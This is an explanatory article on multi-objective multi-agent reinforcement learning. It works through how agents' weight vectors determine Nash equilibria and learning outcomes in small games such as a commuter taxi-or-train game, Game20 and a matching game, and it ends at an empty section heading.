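# Multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning with differing preferences: how weight vectors shape joint policies and convergence

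## Vector rewards, weight vectors and equilibrium

Multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies several agents learning by trial and error in one environment, each with more than one objective. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as a traffic signal controller or a simulated driver. Its objectives usually conflict, as low cost and speed do, and two agents may balance them differently. The field combines reinforcement learning with game theory, where work on games with several payoffs per player goes back to the 1950s. Its two recurring questions are which combinations of behaviour are stable when agents weigh the objectives differently, and whether agents that all learn at once reach such a combination.

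### From one reward to several

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives the example of a traffic signal, in which the state is the length of each queue, the actions are the signal phases, and the reward is minus the number of waiting vehicles.

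Safety matters at a junction as well as short queues, so Röpke replaces the single number with a reward vector, which has one number per objective. A signal setting with an average delay of 10 minutes per vehicle and a safety score of 9 out of 10 has the vector (−10, 9). A setting with a delay of 8 minutes and a safety score of 7 has the vector (−8, 7). The delay is negative so that higher is better on both objectives.

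To choose between them a controller needs a weight vector: non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to 1. Linear scalarisation multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety, the first setting scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 9 = 3.3 and the second scores 2.5, so this controller prefers the first. Now give a second controller the same weights the other way round. Its scores are −4.3 and −3.5, and it prefers the second setting. The two controllers agree on every fact about the two outcomes and still rank them in opposite orders. (Weights also depend on units. If the first controller measured delay in seconds and kept its weights, its ranking would flip.)

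Some vectors can be compared without weights. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Röpke's third setting, (−12, 7), is as safe as the second, (−8, 7), but has a longer delay. The second setting therefore dominates the third, and no controller that puts any weight on delay will choose the third. Neither of the first two settings dominates the other.

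A fourth setting, (−9, 7.5), shows a limit of linear weights. None of the other three dominates it, but no weight vector ranks it first, because running each of the first two settings half the time gives (−9, 8) on average. A controller that had to keep delay below 9.5 minutes and safety above 7.2 in every period would still choose the fourth setting, but no weighted sum expresses that requirement.

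### Markov games, best responses and the Nash gap

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses the multi-objective version, in which each reward function returns a vector. Each agent's expected total reward vector depends on the joint policy, which consists of all the agents' policies. A Markov game with one state and one step is a one-shot game, in which all agents act once, at the same time, and receive their rewards.

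*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-shot example small enough to work by hand. Two commuters, X and Y, travel between the same two places. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and if both take it they split the fare. A train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30 minutes. Each vector below lists cost first and time second.

| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
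|---|---|---|
| X takes the taxi | X (−10, −10), Y (−10, −10) | X (−20, −10), Y (−5, −30) |
| X takes the train | X (−5, −30), Y (−20, −10) | X (−5, −30), Y (−5, −30) |

Suppose X gives cost a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3. The train is then worth −12.5 to X, a shared taxi −10 and a taxi alone −17. An agent's best response is the policy that serves it best given what the others do, and X's best response is to copy Y. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing only its own policy.

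Which equilibria exist depends on Y's weights as well:

- If Y has the same weights as X, both taking the taxi is an equilibrium and so is both taking the train. There is a third, in which each takes the taxi with probability 9/14.
- If Y puts 0.3 on cost and 0.7 on time, Y takes the taxi whatever X does. The only equilibrium is the shared taxi.
- If Y puts 0.9 on cost and 0.1 on time, Y always takes the train. X follows, and ends up with −12.5 instead of −10.

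X's own weights, the fares and the timetable are the same in all three cases. The whole weight profile, the list of everyone's weight vectors, determines the equilibria.

The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium. Lin and colleagues define it as the largest gain in weighted reward that any one agent could make by changing only its own policy:

Nash gap(π) = max over agents i and policies π′ᵢ of wᵢ · [Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)]

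Here π is the joint policy, π₋ᵢ the policies of everyone except agent i, wᵢ agent i's weight vector and Vᵢ its expected total reward vector. The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose X rides alone in the taxi, Y takes the train, and both commuters put a weight of 0.7 on cost. X would gain 4.5 by switching to the train and Y would gain 2.5 by joining the taxi, so the gap is 4.5. If the weights on cost are instead 0.3 for X and 0.9 for Y, neither can gain by switching, so the gap for the same joint choice is zero.

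### What known weights settle, and what they leave open

If the weights are linear, fixed and known, the multi-objective problem becomes an ordinary one, called the scalarised game. This game replaces each agent's reward vector with its weighted sum and keeps the same states, actions and transition probabilities. Each agent values every joint policy as it did before, because the weighted sum of average rewards equals the average of the weighted sums.

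What game theorists know about ordinary games then applies. John Nash proved that every finite one-shot game has an equilibrium if agents may randomise. For Markov games with a fixed number of steps, Lin and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists by working backwards. They find an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every state at the last step, add the resulting values to the rewards of the step before, and repeat. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also as hard as in ordinary games. Röpke notes that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players, which puts it in a class that researchers believe is intractable in general.

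Scalarising can also change the type of game the agents play. *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) recounts Shapley and Rigby's 1959 observation that a two-player game with opposed payoffs may stop being zero-sum once the players weigh those payoffs differently. Suppose one player receives (a, b) and the other receives (−a, −b). If the first player cares only about the first objective and the second player only about the second, their payoffs are a and −b, which need not sum to zero. Losing the zero-sum property matters because linear programming solves two-player zero-sum one-shot games efficiently.

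Röpke calls it a frequent misconception that the weights can simply be fixed in advance. Priorities can change, because clearing long queues at the traffic signal may matter most at rush hour and low emissions at night. Weights may also be unknown while the agents learn. The 2019 survey by Rădulescu and colleagues gives the examples of objectives that stand for goods on an open market, whose prices change before learning ends, and of a patient who cannot say exactly how to weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. A utility function is any rule that turns a reward vector into a single number, and the weighted sum is the linear case. For a single agent, the usual solution is a coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every utility function the user might turn out to have. With several self-interested agents, each would need a separate set of best responses for every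 combination of the others' behaviour, and the survey warns that this may quickly become infeasible.

When weights are private, each agent has to respond to the others' likely weights, so the relevant equilibrium concept becomes Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A game with non-linear utilities may have no Nash equilibrium if agents apply their utility functions to their average rewards rather than to each separate outcome.

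### Whose rewards and whose utility

Before looking for an equilibrium, it helps to know whose interests the agents serve. The survey classifies problems by their rewards and utilities. The reward vector may be shared, so that every agent receives the same one, or individual. The utility may belong to the team or to each agent separately, or a designer may judge outcomes by social welfare, which combines the agents' separate utilities. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020), a three-page summary of the survey, matches each setting with a suitable kind of solution.

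| Reward vector | Utility | Suitable solution |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Team | Coverage set |
| Shared | Social welfare | Mechanism design: payments that make honesty about preferences worthwhile |
| Shared | Individual | Equilibrium, or negotiation over a coverage set |
| Individual | Social welfare | Mechanism design |
| Individual | Individual | Equilibrium, with coverage sets as possible best responses |

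The table leaves out individual rewards with a team utility because the survey describes that pairing as unrealistic. Two agents with identical weights but different reward vectors have different utilities, and their interests can conflict.

Agents that share a reward vector can still disagree. In the survey's example, a group of friends let their software agents pick one holiday for all of them. Everyone gets the same price, the same walk to the beach and the same hours of sun, but they quarrel because they value these things differently. Agents with a shared vector do agree on which outcomes are Pareto-dominated, while agents with individual vectors may not. For X, the shared taxi dominates the outcome where X rides alone and Y takes the train, because sharing halves X's cost and takes the same time. For Y, neither outcome dominates, because the shared taxi is faster than the train but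 costs more.

Most work on agents with conflicting weights falls in the table's last row. That row includes the commuters, as well as drivers who each pay their own toll and lose their own time. It also includes the Markov games of Lin and colleagues and the agents in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025), each of which adjusts its policy to increase the dot product of its own weight and reward vectors.

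A team may give its members different weights to divide the work. Success is still measured by the team's utility, so this case belongs under team utility however much the members differ. A single controller could in principle choose every agent's action, but this becomes impractical because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. N agents with ten actions each have 10^N joint actions.

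### Learning beside other learners

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. For a single agent in a fixed, finite environment, it provably finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action and shrinks the corrections to its estimates at a suitable rate. Shrinking the corrections averages out the noise around each true value, which stays fixed because the environment does.

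When other agents are also learning, an action no longer has a fixed value. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. If A always plays rock, B should always play paper. But A is learning too and will move away from rock, and then paper is no longer B's best choice. The rules of the game stay the same, but the environment is non-stationary from B's perspective because the same action in the same state brings different rewards at different times. Researchers call this the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms.

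How much the moving target matters depends on the weights. Let p be the probability that Y takes the taxi. For X, who puts a weight of 0.7 on cost, the taxi is worth −17 + 7p and the train −12.5. As Y's learning moves p from 0.2 to 0.9, the taxi's value rises from −15.6 to −10.7, and X's best choice switches from train to taxi. For a commuter with a weight of 0.7 on time, the taxi's value also varies, between −13 and −10, but the train is worth −22.5, so the taxi is always the better choice. Learning can still work in some games without the general guarantee, but someone has to show that it does for each game.

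### Four questions to keep apart

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the game, and proving that one exists doesn't involve learning. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. When both commuters put a weight of 0.7 on cost, taking the train together and sharing a taxi are both equilibria, but the train gives each commuter −12.5 and the shared taxi gives each −10. Neither commuter gains by leaving the train alone, because taking a taxi alone gives −17.

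The existence of an equilibrium does not show that learners reach one. If X starts in the taxi and Y on the train, and each then chooses every day the best response to what the other did the day before, these two commuters swap places forever, although the game has three equilibria. If they instead take turns revising their choices, one commuter each day, the first revision puts them together, where they stay. Convergence means that the policies themselves approach a fixed joint policy, not just that their averages over time settle. The commuters who swap forever each take the taxi half the time, and that average is not an equilibrium.

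Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes their algorithms need, but they assume a solver that returns exact Nash equilibria, so the bound limits the amount of data required but not the computation.

A direct test of whether agents have reached an equilibrium is to search for one agent's best deviation while holding all the other agents' policies fixed, then repeat this for each agent. Rising rewards do not show an equilibrium, and neither do flat learning curves, since agents can stop improving for many reasons. The search is exact in a small game, but in a large one it is usually another round of reinforcement learning. If that round misses a profitable deviation, the measured Nash gap will be too low.

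A small Nash gap, even when measured accurately, does not guarantee that agents' rewards are close to their equilibrium rewards. Suppose agent 1 chooses A or B and agent 2 chooses C or D. Both agents receive 100 under (A, C) and 0 under (A, D). Under (B, C), agent 1 receives 1 and agent 2 receives 2. Under (B, D), both receive 1. The only equilibrium is (A, C). At (B, D), the Nash gap is only 1, but each agent receives 99 less than at the equilibrium.

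## A two-player game solved for every pair of weights

Changing one commuter's weights changed the equilibria available to both. In a slightly more symmetrical game, we can list every equilibrium for every pair of weights, then check where learning agents end up. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023) designed such a game, Game20, in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*. The row player (Row) and the column player (Column) each choose L or R once, at the same time. Both receive the same vector of two rewards.

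| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Row plays R | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

The vector (3, 1) dominates (2, 1), and (1, 3) dominates (1, 2), so each mismatch is worse than one of the two matches. Neither match dominates the other. A player prefers (3, 1) if its weight on objective 1 is above 1/2, and (1, 3) if that weight is below 1/2.

### Best responses

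Let w be Row's weight on objective 1 and v be Column's, so their weights on objective 2 are 1 − w and 1 − v. Let p be the probability that Row plays L, and q the probability that Column does.

Row never has to trade one objective against the other. If Column plays L, Row gets one more unit of objective 1 by playing L instead of R, and objective 2 stays the same. That is worth w. If Column plays R, Row loses one unit of objective 2 by playing L, and objective 1 stays the same. That costs 1 − w. Averaged over Column's behaviour:

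Row's gain from L over R = qw − (1 − q)(1 − w) = q − (1 − w)

Row's best response is therefore L when w > 1 − q and R when w < 1 − q, and Row is indifferent when w = 1 − q. If Column always plays the same action, Row copies it as long as both of Row's weights are positive.

Column faces a trade every time. If Row plays L, Column gets two more units of objective 1 and one less of objective 2 by playing L, which is worth 2v − (1 − v) = 3v − 1. If Row plays R, Column gets one more unit of objective 1 and two less of objective 2, which is worth v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2. The average is:

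Column's gain from L over R = p(3v − 1) + (1 − p)(3v − 2) = p − (2 − 3v)

So L is a best response for Column when v is at least (2 − p)/3. For example, a Column with equal weights plays L if Row plays L at least half the time.

### The map of equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (p, q) that satisfies both conditions. For any w strictly between 0 and 1, the equilibria are as follows.

| Column's weight v | Equilibria | Reward vectors |
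|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | (R, R) | (1, 3) |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | (R, R) | (1, 3) |
| | (L, L) | (3, 1) |
| | Mixed: p = 2 − 3v, q = 1 − w | (1 + 3(1 − w)(1 − v), 1 + 3wv) |
| Above 2/3 | (L, L) | (3, 1) |

When v is below 1/3, Column does better with R whatever Row does, so Row also plays R. When v is above 2/3, the same holds for L. Between these thresholds, each player wants to match the other, so (L, L) and (R, R) are both equilibria. At each threshold, Column is indifferent between L and R against one of Row's actions, which adds a line of further equilibria. For instance, when v = 1/3, Row can play L while Column plays L with any probability of at least 1 − w.

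Both gains are zero at the mixed equilibrium. Row's probability p has to make Column indifferent, so p depends on Column's weight, and likewise q depends on Row's weight. Oddly, the more the players value objective 1, the less of it they receive at this equilibrium. With w = v = 0.5 the mixed equilibrium gives (1.75, 1.75), and with w = v = 0.6 it gives (1.48, 2.08).

Row's weight has no effect on which of the two matches are stable. When w = 0.9 and v = 0.3, the only equilibrium is (R, R), which is worth 1.2 to Row, although (L, L) would be worth 2.8. When the weights are swapped, so that w = 0.3 and v = 0.9, the only equilibrium is (L, L), which is worth 1.6 to Row and 2.8 to Column. Column gets its favourite outcome in both cases. This asymmetry comes from the reward table, in which Row's choice affects only one objective at a time and Column's choice always affects both. The rules give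 Column no extra power, and both players move simultaneously.

Mannion and Rădulescu write that the game has three equilibria when Row's weight is between 0.34 and 0.66, but the payoffs show that this happens when Column's weight is in that range. Their table of results agrees with the payoffs. For w = 0.62 and v = 0.38, it lists a mixed equilibrium in which Row plays L with probability 0.86 and Column plays L with probability 0.38. The payoffs give the same values, 2 − 3 × 0.38 and 1 − 0.62. Swapping the weights would give 0.14 and 0.62. The table also lists several equilibria for w = 0 and v = 0.5, where Row's weight is well outside the range.

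The same swap seems to occur in a second passage, which reports very few undominated equilibria when Column's weight is 1 and Row's is between 0 and 0.4. By the derivation, Column always plays L when its weight is 1, so (L, L) is the only equilibrium for every positive w. The description does fit the case where Row's weight is 1 and Column's is between 0 and 0.4. A heat map with swapped axes would explain both passages.

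### How good the equilibria are

Mannion and Rădulescu compared the equilibria with the Pareto front, the set of reward vectors that no other joint policy dominates. They searched a grid of 101 policies and 101 weights for each player and found at least one undominated equilibrium for every pair of linear weights. The derivation confirms this without a grid, since (R, R) is an equilibrium whenever v is at most 2/3 and (L, L) whenever v is at least 1/3. (The guarantee fails for the one non-linear utility function they tried.)

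The mixed equilibrium is usually dominated. If the players randomise separately, the best trade-offs in which both mix satisfy p = 3q − 1, and the mixed equilibrium satisfies this only when w = v. For w = 0.62 and v = 0.38, the equilibrium gives about (1.71, 1.71). The players would get (1.75, 1.75) if each tossed a separate coin, and (2, 2) if both followed the same coin toss.

Dominance between vectors is a weak test, because an undominated outcome can still be worse for both players than another. If w = v = 0.6, both players value (L, L) at 2.2 and (R, R) at only 1.8. Yet (R, R) is an equilibrium, and its vector (1, 3) is on the Pareto front because a player with other weights could prefer it. Throughout the middle region, one match is worse for both players whenever both weights lie on the same side of 1/2. When the weights lie on opposite sides, the players disagree about which match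 is better. With w = 0.62 and v = 0.38, Row gets 2.24 at (L, L) and 1.76 at (R, R), and Column gets the reverse. The mixed equilibrium gives each player about 1.71, which is less than either match gives.

### When Row ignores an objective

The map changes if Row's weight is exactly 0 or 1. With w = 1, Row's gain from L is q, so Row is indifferent when Column never plays L, because objective 1 is then 1 whatever Row does. Every joint policy with q = 0 and p no higher than 2 − 3v is therefore an equilibrium. Its reward vector is (1, 3 − p), which (1, 3) dominates unless p is zero.

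In the most extreme profile, w = 1 and v = 0, this covers every value of p from 0 to 1. Column cares only about objective 2 and receives between 2 and 3, depending on a choice by Row. That choice doesn't affect Row's own payoff, so Row has no reason to give Column the extra unit.

When w = 0, the problem is reversed, and Row is indifferent when Column always plays L. The extra equilibria have q = 1 and p ≥ 2 − 3v. They give (2 + p, 1), which (3, 1) dominates unless p = 1. Column is never indifferent when v is 0 or 1, because its gain from L is p − 2 when v = 0 and p + 1 when v = 1, and neither can be zero.

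A very small weight on the neglected objective removes the dominated outcomes. At w = 0.99 and v = 0, Row loses 0.01 by playing L against R, and (R, R) is the only equilibrium. General results for games with vector rewards often assume strictly positive weights for this reason.

### Where independent learners ended up

Mannion and Rădulescu then let two agents learn the game with an independent actor-critic. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and, as Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, treats the other agent as part of the environment. The critic stores an estimated reward vector Q(a) for each of the agent's own actions. The actor stores one parameter per action, and a softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities. An episode has three steps:

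1. Each agent draws an action from its policy and observes the reward vector.
2. It moves Q(a) for that action a small way, 1% in this experiment, towards the observed vector.
3. It computes the utility of its current policy from its Q-values and adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises this utility fastest.

With linear weights and two actions, the third step changes the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) by 2αp(1 − p) times Row's estimated gain from L over R, where α = 0.05 is the actor's learning rate. Column's update has the same form with q. Each agent therefore moves towards the action that currently looks better, but moves slowly once it is nearly certain to play one action.

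Each weight profile had 100 runs of 20,000 episodes. A run counted as converged to an equilibrium if every action probability was within 0.02 of its equilibrium value. This criterion measures distance between policies, but here it also limits the Nash gap. With w = 0.62 and v = 0.38, neither player in a run that close to (R, R) could gain more than about 0.017 by deviating.

The table below gives the results for seven of the eight linear weight profiles, arranged by the value of w + 3v − 2.

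| w | v | Ended at (L, L) | Ended at (R, R) | w + 3v − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | −2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | −0.5 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 13% | 86% | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.48 | 49% | 51% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 |

(For w = 0.62 and v = 0.38, the text of the paper gives 96% as the combined share of the two matches. The 13% and 86% appear both in the results table and in the legend of a figure.)

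No run ended at a mixed equilibrium because the players' best responses amplify small errors until both players are at one of the matches. Row's gain from L is how far q is above its mixed-equilibrium value, and Column's gain is how far p is above its own. If q drifts slightly above its equilibrium value, p starts to rise, which pushes q higher still.

### Why 86% of runs reached (R, R)

With weights w = 0.62 and v = 0.38, (R, R) came out more than six times as often as (L, L), even though the weights look balanced. Each player puts 0.62 on its favourite objective and gets as much from (L, L) as the other player gets from (R, R).

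The explanation lies in where the agents begin. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, give the algorithm with every parameter and Q-value set to zero, so both agents start by playing L half the time. The documentation of ramo, the software library that Mannion and Rădulescu used, lists no option for a different start. At p = q = 1/2 the true gains from L over R are:

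- for Row, w − 1/2, which is 0.12
- for Column, 3(v − 1/2), which is −0.36

Row begins to move towards L and Column towards R, but Column's incentive is three times as strong. By changing its action, Column shifts three units of reward in total, two on one objective and one on the other, while Row shifts only one. Column also has less far to go, because R becomes the better action for Row once q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, and both players then move towards (R, R). For both to move towards (L, L) instead, Row would have to raise p from 0.5 to 0.86 before q reached 0.38.

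The argument extends to any weights in the region with three equilibria. If the Q-values were exact and the steps very small, the larger of two opposed incentives would always decide the outcome. The agents would reach (L, L) when (w − 1/2) + 3(v − 1/2) is positive, or equivalently when w + 3v is above 2, and (R, R) when it is below 2. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten derived the same dividing line from a different criterion, risk dominance. The risk-dominant equilibrium of the two is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating unilaterally. With w = 0.62 and v = 0.38, Row would lose 0.62 by leaving (L, L) and Column would lose 0.14, a product of about 0.09. Row would lose 0.38 by leaving (R, R) and Column would lose 0.86, a product of about 0.33, so (R, R) is risk-dominant.

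Early Q-values are a likely cause of the 13% of runs that went the other way. They start at zero and all the rewards are positive, so an action looks better simply because an agent has tried it more often. Suppose Column plays L in 30 of the first 50 episodes, while Row is still close to an even mixture. Column's estimates are then about 0.41 for L and 0.35 for R, although the true values are 1.57 and 1.93, so Column shifts toward L for a while even though R is better. A fair coin lands heads at least 30 times in 50 tosses about one time in ten.

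With equal weights of 0.5, neither player has an incentive to change strategy at the start, because p = q = 1/2 is the mixed equilibrium. Chance therefore decides the outcome, and the split of 45 to 55 is consistent with 100 fair coin tosses. At w = 0.61 and v = 0.48 the rule favours (L, L), but only by 0.05, and the observed split was again close to even. These are the only three profiles in the experiment with both weights strictly between 0 and 1, and only one of them tests the rule properly, so the evidence for it inside the region is thin. Running more such profiles with w + 3v well away from 2 would easily settle whether the rule holds there.

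The shares also don't measure the sizes of the basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which learning leads to each equilibrium, because all 100 runs started from the same point. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, varied the starting point in Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate, but a player does worse by cooperating if the other doesn't. Ordinary policy gradient, in which each agent follows the slope of its own expected reward, reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the starting points on a 21 × 21 grid.

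Shcherbinin and colleagues build on a 2022 theorem by Giannou and colleagues that such learners converge if they start close enough to a suitably stable equilibrium. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium they reach if they start farther away. It also requires step sizes that shrink over time, whereas the learning rates in ramo are constant by default.

The outcome depends on the learning algorithm as well as the starting point. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents may learn the strategy of cooperating until someone defects. In an idealised model of the learning process, between 1/16 and 3/4 of the possible starting configurations lead to this cooperative equilibrium. A learning rate below 1 can increase that share when the agents care enough about the future and explore little. Another learning rule might therefore divide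 the runs of Game20 among outcomes differently, even with the same weights and starting point.

### A dominated outcome that learners do reach

The eighth profile is w = 1 and v = 0, where Row is indifferent whenever Column plays R. Mannion and Rădulescu found 34% of runs at the vector (1, 2), with Row always playing L, and another 45% at (1, 2.01). No run reached (1, 3), the only undominated equilibrium.

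A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so Column always has some small chance of playing L, and this makes playing L slightly better for Row. Row is therefore never completely indifferent, and its only incentive is to move towards the worst equilibrium for Column. This incentive fades as Column settles on R. It explains the direction of the drift, but not exactly how far each run went.

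The same explanation is consistent with the other two profiles that have several equilibria and a Row weight of 0 or 1. When w = 0, R is the better choice for Row if there is any chance that Column plays R. With v = 0.5, Column then follows Row, and all 100 runs reached (R, R). When w = 1 and v = 0.6, Row favours L, Column follows, and all 100 runs reached (L, L).

Mannion and Rădulescu take the result at w = 1 and v = 0 as evidence that strong disagreement makes undominated equilibria harder to reach. In this game, however, the dominated outcomes are stable because of the zero weight. At w = 0.99 the disagreement is almost as strong, but (1, 3) is the only equilibrium vector left.

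That wouldn't necessarily help a learner in practice. Suppose Row has drifted to p = 0.99 while Column has settled on R. Row gains only 0.01 by switching to R, and the update shrinks further because Row already plays L almost every time. Twenty thousand more episodes at the same learning rate would lower p to about 0.988. An experiment of this length could easily end near (1, 2) even though there is no equilibrium there. Mannion and Rădulescu did not run this profile.

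### Measuring how far two weight vectors agree

To put a number on disagreement, Mannion and Rădulescu took a grid of 40,401 possible reward vectors, with each objective running from 1 to 3. They computed both players' utilities for every vector and compared the two lists with a function from the software library scikit-learn. The function returns R², the coefficient of determination, which says how well one list predicts the other. For linear weights their values match this formula:

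R² = 1 − 2(w − v)² / (v² + (1 − v)²)

The numerator grows with the difference between the weights, and the denominator reflects how much Column's utility varies over the grid. Equal weights give 1, and weights of 1 and 0 give −1, which Mannion and Rădulescu call a perfect negative correlation.

That description is too strong. According to the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, R² can be negative because a prediction can be arbitrarily bad, and always guessing the average scores 0. A value of −1 means that Row's utility predicts Column's with twice the squared error of always guessing the average. The ordinary correlation at w = 1 and v = 0 is zero, because the two objectives vary independently over the grid. R² also depends on which player's utility is used to predict the other's. It is 0 for w = 0 and v = 0.5, but 0.5 for w = 0.5 and v = 0.

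R² is a poor guide to the equilibria. With w = v = 0.6, the players agree completely and R² is 1, yet (R, R) is stable and worse for both of them. With w = 0.9 and v = 0.2, R² is about −0.44, yet the only equilibrium is on the Pareto front. With v = 0, lowering w from 1 to 0.99 raises R² only from −1 to −0.96 but removes every dominated equilibrium.

Mannion and Rădulescu noticed areas of fairly high agreement in which few equilibria were undominated. They suggest that the payoffs, and whether the equilibria are pure or mixed, also matter. The payoffs must matter, because R² is computed from the weights and the grid, not from the game's four reward vectors. Swapping (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the reward table would leave every R² unchanged, but Row's weight would then decide which matches are stable.

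## A matching game in which opposed weights stop learning from settling

In Game20, 99% of runs settled on a match when the players' weights on objective 1 were 0.62 and 0.38, although the players preferred different matches. In other games, opposed weights keep learners from ever settling. The matching game is a constructed illustration of this, not a published benchmark. Row and Column each choose L or R, and both receive the same reward vector. Objective 1 gives a reward of 1 if their actions match, and objective 2 gives a reward of 1 if they differ.

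| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Row plays R | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The players receive the same reward vector, but each has its own utility. Rădulescu and colleagues count this combination among the most difficult in their classification.

### Coordination on one side of 1/2, conflict across it

As in Game20, w and v are Row's and Column's weights on objective 1, and p and q are their probabilities of playing L. Their actions match with probability m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Row's expected utility is

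wm + (1 − w)(1 − m) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)m

and Column's has the same form with v in place of w. Each player therefore cares only about m. A player with a weight above 1/2 wants m to be high, and a player with a weight below 1/2 wants it to be low. In terms of actions:

- Row's gain from L over R = (2w − 1)(2q − 1)
- Column's gain from L over R = (2v − 1)(2p − 1)

| Weights on objective 1 | Nash equilibria |
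|---|---|
| Both above 1/2 | (L, L), (R, R), and p = q = 1/2 |
| Both below 1/2 | (L, R), (R, L), and p = q = 1/2 |
| One above and one below 1/2 | Only p = q = 1/2 |

This is a coordination game when both weights are on the same side of 1/2, even if one player cares much more than the other. When the weights are on opposite sides, anything that raises one player's utility lowers the other's, so the game is one of pure conflict. If v = 1 − w, the two utilities always sum to 1 and the game is matching pennies. Other opposed weights also give matching pennies after one player's utility is rescaled. A player with a weight of 1/2 is indifferent between all outcomes.

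Dominance between reward vectors does not narrow down the outcomes. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent alone can reach a reward vector that dominates its current one. Every joint policy here gives the vector (m, 1 − m), and no such vector dominates another, so every joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, proves that a finite game always has deterministic Pareto-Nash equilibria if a single vector-valued function records the change in every agent's rewards whenever that agent alone switches action. A shared reward vector is such a function. The matching game has four deterministic Pareto-Nash equilibria for any weights, but with opposed weights it has no deterministic Nash equilibrium.

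### Gradient play around the mixed equilibrium

Suppose that each player keeps adjusting its probability of L in proportion to its current gain from L over R. This is gradient ascent, since the gain is the slope of the player's expected utility. Write x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2 for the distances from the mixed equilibrium. If the steps are very small, the policies follow

dx/dt = 2(2w − 1)y

dy/dt = 2(2v − 1)x

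The eigenvalues of this linear system are ±2√((2w − 1)(2v − 1)). When the weights are on the same side of 1/2, one eigenvalue is positive, so a small displacement from the equilibrium grows exponentially. When they are on opposite sides, both eigenvalues are imaginary, so the displacement rotates without growing or shrinking.

When w = v = 0.8, the eigenvalues are ±1.2. The sum x + y grows as e^(1.2t) while the difference x − y shrinks, so the players move toward (L, L) if p + q starts above 1 and toward (R, R) if it starts below. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, both players play L with probability 1 after 1.93 units of time (a step of size 0.1 covers 0.1 units). Each then gets 0.8, compared with 0.5 at the mixed equilibrium.

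Lowering Column's weight to v = 0.2 makes the eigenvalues ±1.2i. The policies again start from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. Row plays L a little more often than R, so Column, who gains by differing from Row, moves towards R. Once q is below 1/2, Row starts to move towards R as well. Once p is also below 1/2, Column turns back towards L, and Row later follows. Because x² + y² stays constant, the policies travel round a circle of radius 0.1 and return to their starting point every 5.2 units of time.

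Real learners take steps of finite size η, and each step follows a straight line that ends slightly outside the circle. Every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 1.44η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.7% per step, rising from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 225 steps, or a little over four turns. At that distance the policies reach the edge of the square of possible probabilities, which stops them from moving farther out, and they keep circling. Cutting η to 0.01 delays this to about 22,400 steps but does not prevent it.

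Steps that shrink over time can keep the spiral from growing without limit. If step k has size 1/k^(2/3), the squares of the steps have a finite sum, so the total growth in distance is limited. But the sum of the steps is infinite, so the players keep circling forever.

The cycle slows as a weight approaches 1/2. With w = 0.8 and v = 0.49, one cycle takes about 29 units of time instead of 5.2, so in a short experiment the slow drift could look like convergence. Softmax learners like those in Game20 would cycle too. With exact Q-values, very small steps and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their policies stay on closed curves on which 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)) is constant.

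### Averages that settle while policies do not

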